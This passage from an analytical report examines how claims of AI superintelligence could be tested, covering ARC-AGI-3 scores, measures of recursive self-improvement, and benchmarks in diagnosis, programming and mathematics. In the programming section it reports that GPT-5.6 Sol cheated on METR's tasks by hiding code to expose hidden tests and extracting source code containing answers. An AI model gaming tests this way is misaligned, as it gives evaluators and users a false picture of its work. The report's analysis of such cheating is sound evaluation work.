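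OpenAI had already described the effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

Astra's two scores suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with the adapter. The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the adapter retains the model's reasoning between moves, and human players remember theirs. A criterion still has to name the harness in advance, or a developer can run both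 and announce the higher score.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The benchmark's score is capped at 100%, so it doesn't reflect this lead. Astra's result contradicts ARC Prize's expectation that models would need more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games from little experience of them, but the comparison favours Astra in two ways. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can deliberate at length before each move. People had about 20 minutes per game, and their bonus rewarded finishing games, not saving actions. The 99.9% run was also far more expensive than human play. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while a human attempt cost about $13 plus the $5 bonus for success.

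Astra's prior knowledge is also unknown, so nobody can calculate its intelligence on Chollet's full measure. Private games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the 25 public ones so that such training would help less.

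The benchmark has also changed what Chollet's approach implies about current systems. On the older evidence that Aguilera Briones used, the approach did not support the claim that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize now says that Astra meets the standard the benchmark set, but it still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Whether a narrow criterion needs transfer

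A claim of narrow superintelligence covers only one domain, so a Go program can meet it without being able to learn chess. The number of games the program needed to reach its level of play doesn't matter for this claim either. A test that also requires transfer or fast learning is testing a different claim, about the ability to learn.

This objection is right about transfer to other domains, but it doesn't cover transfer within the domain. A diagnostic system might lead physicians by 15 points on cases that resemble its training cases but trail them by 15 when a familiar disease presents in an unfamiliar way. A test containing only familiar cases would show the lead but not reveal that the system hasn't mastered diagnosis as a whole.

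Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation, including "local generalization", which means handling new examples of a familiar kind. "Broad generalization" extends to a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. A claim to superintelligence at diagnosis requires the broad kind, at least within medicine.

A tester can check for transfer by, for example, keeping every case from certain hospitals, or with certain combinations of diseases, out of the training data and requiring the full margin on those cases separately. The developer shouldn't know which cases the tester has chosen. If the system keeps its lead, memorisation is a much less likely explanation.

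Speed of learning belongs in the criterion when the domain keeps changing. When a new disease appears, for example, the criterion could require the system to outperform specialists again after seeing no more cases than they need to learn to recognise the disease.

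## Self-improvement as a criterion

Some definitions of superintelligence require a system to improve itself, which they usually call "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that people use this phrase in very different ways. Some apply it whenever a model's abilities help produce better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without any human involvement. Current systems already meet the loosest definition, because developers use them to write code for new models. A criterion therefore has to specify what improves, who does the work and how long the improvement must continue.

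### Practice, self-revision and research

A system can get better at a task by practising it, as AlphaZero did at chess by playing against itself. To measure this, a tester can save copies of the program at intervals and play each copy against the same set of opponents. Matches against the program's own earlier versions aren't enough, because it can learn to beat them without becoming stronger in general. Practice made AlphaZero better at chess but not at learning, because its developers had written the learning method, which stayed the same throughout.

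A system can also rewrite its own tools, instructions or code. Chojecki measures such a revision against a frozen copy of the system. Suppose an agent builds itself a better search index, and its score on held-out tasks rises from 78% to 84%. Over the same period, the frozen copy rises from 78% to 80%, perhaps because a website they both use has improved. The revision accounts for four of the six points. The tester also switches off the new index to check that the gain disappears.

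Chojecki multiplies the gain by the share of the work that the agent did, averaged over proposing, making and checking the change. If that share is 90%, a 4-point gain is credited to the agent as 3.6 points. By default, the share for making the change depends on the number of lines edited, so if a person writes the one crucial line out of a hundred, their contribution counts as 1% of that stage.

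The most ambitious version requires a system to speed up the research that produces its successors. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post, grades systems by how much they speed up research labour once people have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate them. Faster labour doesn't speed up a whole project by the same factor, because the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). If a project takes 50 days of human work and 50 days of waiting for experiments, making the work ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55.

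### Why one improvement does not establish a loop

Suppose three systems each start at 100 on an index of ability that has no upper limit. In every round, each system builds its next version with the same computing power and no human help. All three gain 10 points in the first round.

| Round | Each gain is half the previous one | Each gain is 10% | The percentage gain grows by a fifth each round |
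|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 133 | 141 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 161 | 200 |
| 10 | Just under 120 | 259 | 953 |

After one round, nobody can tell the three systems apart, although the one on the left will never pass 120. After two rounds, only a very precise test could separate the other two.

Whether the middle system counts as self-sustaining also depends on the definition. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) calls automated research self-sustaining if each generation, without human input, can improve the next by a larger amount than the previous generation did. The middle system meets this condition if improvement is measured in points, since it gains 10, then 11, then 12.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration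 more strictly, as a growth rate that rises as the technology improves, without any increase in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. The middle system doesn't meet this definition because its growth rate stays at 10%.

Real developers keep adding outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so scores could rise quickly without any help from the models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which feedback competes with the growing difficulty of further research. In this model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can also begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

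A criterion for sustained improvement could require five successive rounds, on a fixed budget and with no human changes, in which each percentage gain is at least as large as the one before. The system on the left would fail in the second round, when its gain drops from 10% to 4.5%. The other two would pass, though that wouldn't guarantee a similar gain in a sixth round.

### A definition that includes self-improvement

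Chojecki's Kardashev-style scale makes self-improvement part of what "superintelligence" means. The scale runs from fixed scripts at level 0 to AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. It combines ten scores, for abilities such as planning, memory and the use of tools, into one index between 0 and 1. The self-improvement coefficient, κ, is the slope of this index against the resources spent:

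κ = change in index / resources spent

If an agent spends $1 million on improving itself and its index rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the slope κ is 0.03 per million dollars. The curvature is the change in κ as spending continues. If the next million adds only 0.02, the curvature is negative.

Level 5 requires the agent to outperform groups of human experts by the standardised margin described earlier, and also sets thresholds for coordination, accurate prediction and cost. Three more requirements concern improvement:

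- The curvature must be zero or positive in at least 80% of task families, and no more than slightly negative in the rest.
- An innovation score must reach 0.8. It depends on how often the agent adds a useful new tool or successfully revises itself.
- The index must be at least two steps above its value at level 4. A step can, for example, multiply the odds of success by a fixed number.

Chojecki describes the curvature requirement as "sustained positive curvature", but the formula also allows zero. A system that never changes has zero slope and zero curvature, so it passes. Only the innovation score requires the system to keep changing, and it counts improvements regardless of size. Ten revisions that each add a tenth of a point count for more than one revision that adds five points. The score is also calibrated to the typical rates of leading systems, so an agent could pass one year and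 fail the next because its competitors had sped up.

Curvature is also hard to measure. Suppose a tester measures the index three times, at equal intervals of spending, with a standard error of one point each time. The difference between the two gains then has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the measured gains are three points and then four, the system may be speeding up or slowing down.

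Even with exact measurements, Chojecki's two scales, the odds of success and the remaining shortfall, can give opposite answers about whether improvement is accelerating. Suppose a system's score in some family goes from 10% to 15% to 21%, with equal spending on each step. Its odds of success rise by 59% and then 51%, so improvement is slowing on that scale. The shortfall shrinks by 5.6% and then 7.1%, so improvement is accelerating on the other scale. Fixing the scale in advance wouldn't show which result is right. Both scales become infinite at a perfect score, so neither works there.

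The scale's "closure" tests for lower levels are more practical. For maintenance closure at level 2, an agent must keep at least 80% of its index for seven days, without human repairs, while testers change the interfaces and software it relies on. For expansion closure, it must find, install and use a new kind of tool. The resulting gain must be statistically significant and disappear when testers remove the tool. Outsiders can check the results of both tests, but neither test shows that gains will compound.

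Chojecki also offers a proof that a level 3 system will reach level 5 after using a finite amount of resources. The proof assumes that the rate of improvement keeps rising, that every score below its threshold climbs at some minimum speed, and that the system's lead over experts grows until it is large enough. The main reason to doubt the conclusion is that progress might level off, and these assumptions exclude that possibility.

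The improvement rate can't rise forever, because the index can't exceed 1. An index of 0.6 that gained at least 0.01 per million dollars would reach 1 after at most $40 million. The proof could still work if the system passed every threshold before then, but finding out whether a real system would do so requires measurement.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a test that the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

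This is good evidence of superhuman performance at a narrow task, compared with a person who has a working day to do it rather than the best engineers given a month. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. If optimising code took 20% of the time in a research project and became 52 times faster, the whole project would go about 1.24 times as fast.

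Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% therefore shows progress between models, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers.

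In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent can make a real discovery without improving its successor, so a test of the research loop has to check whether each gain improves the next model.

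Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where "collaborates" means that it does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

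Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that there is a risk in using AI to evaluate AI work.

The index measures a share of the work, not its speed. If 26% of all working time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If people spent as long supervising Claude as they used to spend doing the work, research wouldn't go any faster.

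Anthropic also has a threshold for the speed of progress, a sustained twofold acceleration. In its September 2026 system card, it did not find that this threshold had been met. Meeting it would be a major change, but it wouldn't show that there was a self-sustaining loop. For example, if research used to add 10 points a year and now adds 20 every year, its pace has doubled but is no longer increasing.

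Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

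### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to ask whether the feedback inside AI companies is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their simplified model, acceleration sustains itself if

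return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. The researchers measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to this index, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale.

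Nobody has measured the remaining link well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would need to be. They find that each additional index point must raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

One estimate of the self-improvement loop's strength compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold benefit by the end. The benefit therefore grows by about 9% per point, which puts the loop's strength at about 0.6, too weak for the acceleration to sustain itself. Progress can continue at this strength, but its percentage rate falls unless outside inputs grow. For example, a system that starts at 100 points and gains 10 every round grows by 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3%.

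Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and modest changes to its inputs reverse the result. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The tenfold figure is another published estimate they cite, and the last row is a hypothetical case.

| Assumption | Needed per index point | Estimated per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
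| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Productivity rises to 1.5 times over the first 11 points, then to 4 times over the last 5 | 15% | About 20% over the last 5 |

The last row matters because Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and an average over the whole period would hide a recent rise. But they consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold a year as companies run more AI agents, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

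An acceleration could also be temporary or confined to a few abilities. If software uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, optimising it can at most double its speed. AI may therefore produce a "growth spurt" on the parts of model-building that are easy to check, then stall on the others. A model might also get better at optimising training code every month without getting better at medicine, which may require data that optimisation doesn't supply. In METR's note, two of the paper's co-authors describe these as possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

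### Capability or process

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues say definitions should specify capabilities, not processes. On this view, self-improvement may cause superintelligence or result from it, but it isn't part of the definition. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four possible routes to ASI, alongside scaling up AGI, new kinds of AI, and large groups of cooperating systems. Good treated self-improvement as a consequence, because he thought an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines and "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion.

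Cunningham and colleagues explain that the explosion may not follow, because good ideas may become harder to find or research may have to wait for computing power. A machine could therefore be far better than any person at AI research and still fail a requirement for accelerating improvement. Such a failure would reflect the machine's circumstances as well as its intelligence. Self-sustaining improvement also may not belong to a single system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how improvements shared between organisations can make a whole research field self-amplifying when no organisation is self-amplifying alone.

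Suppose a chess engine beats every human, and its developers then stop changing it. It still plays as well as before. If the definition of superintelligence required continuing self-improvement, this engine would no longer qualify, but an identical copy that was still training would, even though nobody could tell the two apart from their games on the day of the test.

Improving AI systems is itself a measurable capability. Anthropic's training-code test measures part of it, and the grades based on research labour are meant to measure more. This supports adding AI research as a domain, but not requiring every superintelligent system to improve itself. The chess engine would score zero on a test of AI research, but that would not affect how well it plays chess.

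The capability also does not require the system to change. If a model can design better chess engines than any human team, it can still do so after its developers freeze its weights, even though the model itself does not improve.

How much self-improvement matters depends on the claim. It is central to a claim of superintelligence at AI research. A claim of general superintelligence should include it too, since AI research is an important cognitive domain. It is irrelevant to a claim about chess or translation.

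Someone who relies on a narrow system may still want it to keep its lead. A frozen engine can lose its lead when people discover a weakness, as they did with KataGo. The criterion can address this by requiring a new test every year, or a version of Chojecki's maintenance test. Self-improvement doesn't remove the need for these tests and may increase it, because a result applies only to the version tested, and a system that rewrites its own code has to be tested again.

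## Targets for medicine, programming and mathematics

Published claims or definitions of superhuman performance exist for diagnosis, programming and mathematics, but none gives a complete criterion. To judge each one, we have to work out what the test measured, which people the system was compared with and how large its lead was.

### Diagnosis: a large lead over doctors without their books

In 2025 Microsoft presented a diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence". The study behind the announcement, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), more modestly calls the system's performance "superhuman". It used 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series whose cases are chosen to be difficult and instructive.

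Many earlier tests gave a model the entire case at once. Here the doctor or the system had to decide what to find out:

1. Two or three sentences describe the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils did not improve with antibiotics.
2. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case file releases only the findings requested. If the published case doesn't mention a test, this "gatekeeper" invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong turn.
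3. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis. Another model compares it with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

The researchers also totaled the cost of each diagnosis, counting $300 per visit and a US health system's prices for the tests. Using language models as gatekeeper and judge could have distorted the results, so physicians checked both. They flagged eight of 508 gatekeeper replies as potentially problematic. They regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, finding its grading too strict in four.

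The human side consisted of 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Best physician | 41% | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

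Microsoft's system is a harness in which o3 plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one challenges the leading diagnosis and another objects to expensive tests. Since o3 scored 78.6% without the harness, the panel mainly made the diagnoses cheaper.

Chance can't explain the lead. At its low-cost setting, the system was 39 points ahead of the best physician. Assuming that physician completed the average of 36 cases, the lead is still about 20 points after subtracting two standard errors. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the systems' scores cover all 304, but the systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference doesn't favour them. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the lead.

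The test conditions are a better reason for doubt. The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the original cases are online and a quick search could have turned up the answer. But a doctor who suspects a rare tumour would normally look it up, ask a colleague or refer the patient. The system, meanwhile, could still use what it had learned from a great deal of medical writing during training.

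The study doesn't show how much the ban lowered the physicians' scores. Testing a third group with an offline library of textbooks and guidelines that left out the journal's cases could have measured this. The average physician's score would have to quadruple to match the system's low-cost setting, and the best physician's would have to double. Books alone may not close that gap, but specialists might. Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, whose job with such a patient is often to find the right specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with an individual physician or a hospital's whole team.

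The cases also include no healthy patients and no harmless complaints, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. A system might detect a rare disease in 80% of the people who have it but also report it in 5% of those who don't. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, the system would raise about 62 false alarms for every correct detection. It would still score 80% on a benchmark where every patient has the disease.

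The study therefore supports a claim of superhuman accuracy on hard published cases, compared with generalists who have no references. The result is impressive, and later models may well do better, but it doesn't establish superintelligence at diagnosis. That would require a comparison with well-equipped specialists on patients who also include the healthy and the mildly ill.

Nori and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish clinical efficacy and call for tests in everyday practice. A prospective trial, which enrols patients before anyone knows how their illness will turn out, could take two forms. In the first, some clinics get the system and others carry on as usual, which can show whether patients recover more often when their doctors have it. A health service needs to know this, but it doesn't show whether the system is better than doctors. In the second, the system diagnoses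 the same patients as the doctors, by itself and without showing them its answers. This can test a claim of superintelligence, but it can't measure whether the system helps patients recover, because its answers don't affect their treatment.

### Programming: speed, cost and reliability

The best-known target in programming comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its AI 2027 *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", much faster and more cheaply. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a forum post that argues for longer timelines, puts the required speed at 30 times that of a leading company's best engineer, at reasonable cost. Briefly's *Forecast* reports a later version, which also requires that an organisation can run 30 times as many agents as it has human engineers.

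This target requires only that the system match human experts in the quality of its work. The required advantage is in speed, cost and numbers. This suits programming, where many tasks leave little room to do better work than a good engineer. A program that does what the customer wants is worth more if it arrives in an hour than in a week.

The target should specify speed and number of agents separately because one can't always replace the other. If a job has 30 one-day steps and each depends on the one before, an agent working at 30 times human speed finishes in a day, while 30 agents at human speed still need 30 days. If the steps are independent, both arrangements take a day. A company with 200 engineers that met both requirements would have 6,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. On work that divides perfectly, they would match the output of 180,000 copies of that engineer.

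Whether anyone can use this labour depends on its cost. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, an agent that does 30 hours of the engineer's work in one hour is cheaper only if it costs less than $3,000 an hour. "Much cheaper" still needs a figure, such as a tenth of the engineer's cost for the same work, which here would be $300 an hour for the agent.

Because of the word "any", a system that writes excellent code still misses the target if it can't do one thing the best engineer does. The definition leaves the choice of research direction to people, but *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* points out that a team of agents would still have to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. The post also warns that a system could succeed at highly realistic eight-hour tasks in a controlled setting and still be far from doing an engineer's job.

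METR's time horizon measures part of the distance between a model and a programming target. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this length is the time a person would need. A model with an 11-hour horizon might finish an 11-hour task in 20 minutes, so the horizon can't show whether a system meets a speed requirement.

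Few employers would keep an engineer who failed half the time. METR can also calculate a horizon for 80% reliability, which is always shorter. How much shorter depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, and that a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Required reliability | Odds of success | Longest task |
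|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 minutes |

If the odds of success instead fell to a quarter with each doubling in task length, the 80% horizon would be six hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the work they could safely be given. A target should specify the required reliability, preferably based on how often the best engineers succeed at the same tasks.

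The estimate also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests its solution had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

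| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two, its score depends on which of the three rules the tester uses. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% (three of five) if the tester discards the tasks on which it cheated. The effect on a time horizon can be even larger, because discarding attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. For comparison, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with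 a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is right for claims that a system can do an engineer's job, because cheating doesn't give a customer the working program they asked for. But the rule can underestimate ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, after deciding in advance that any further cheating counts as failure.

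METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions because of this. Even if the figures were robust, none would establish that the model is a superhuman coder. With a horizon of 270 hours, it would still fail at half the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The test also doesn't compare the model with the best engineer at an AI company or report the model's speed or cost.

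### Mathematics: from exam questions to open problems

The best model for mathematics may not be the best for programming. According to *AI in math*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, but it scored 164 on the software version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The hardest level of FrontierMath, Tier 4, consists of unpublished research-level problems with definite answers, the hardest of which take a specialist several days. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that in July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems in one run and eight across two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access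 to 28 of those problems and their solutions. However, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%), so there is no sign that access helped, though the numbers are small.

The answer key turned out to be a bigger problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4, which left 43 of the original 50 problems. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 62% on the old version. Epoch AI found that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore useful for comparing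 models but unreliable for measuring how close any of them was to a fixed target.

A nearly perfect score on the corrected Tier 4 would probably exceed what any one mathematician could achieve, because the problems come from so many branches of mathematics. To measure the margin, a tester would have to give mathematicians the whole set and days to work on each problem. Such an exam also can't show that a system is ahead of the entire field, because every problem has a known answer that somebody could work out.

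Open problems remove this limit but bring other difficulties. One is telling whether a problem is really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

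By August 2026 the claims were much stronger. OpenAI published ten new mathematical results by an early version of Astra, with formal proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

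Announcements like this can't give a success rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that the costs, the amount of human help and the contribution of earlier papers are often unclear. Their benchmark addresses most of these shortcomings by fixing the list of problems and the conditions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, including only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

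The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof assistant. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) settled none.

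Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this cost $405. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices at the time, so the harness had metered its spending at too low a rate. Adamczewski and Bloom applied the $300 limit afterwards and didn't count the result. The conjecture, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a set of n numbers built by doubling like this, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős believed that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

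With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution, although some successful ones cost less than $250 each. If OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results leaves out failed attempts, it is a poor guide to the cost of solving a problem chosen beforehand.

A score of 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean, especially if it must first rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. The benchmark also tests only problem solving. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems.

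Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a large release by OpenAI that month. Mathematicians and AI systems produced the 17 solutions between them in about two months with unknown budgets, so this total doesn't replace the 3% that one system achieved under fixed conditions.

### What an accepted proof settles

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within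 two days, after experts found a significant error, and later corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of success. A formal proof is much better evidence, but people still have to judge whether the written argument is sound and whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

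The first question arose with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can break down, which would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. It supplied a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. For example, one bound in OpenAI's paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean bound requires five, so it is weaker.

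In a small experiment, researchers gave Astra a true statement about a polynomial and a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, then asked for the proof in Lean. Astra returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The evidence for success is strong if the target was to solve the problem, but weaker if it was to write a correct and useful paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had so far learned very little from it. Human mathematicians were also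 close to a solution, and two of them accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

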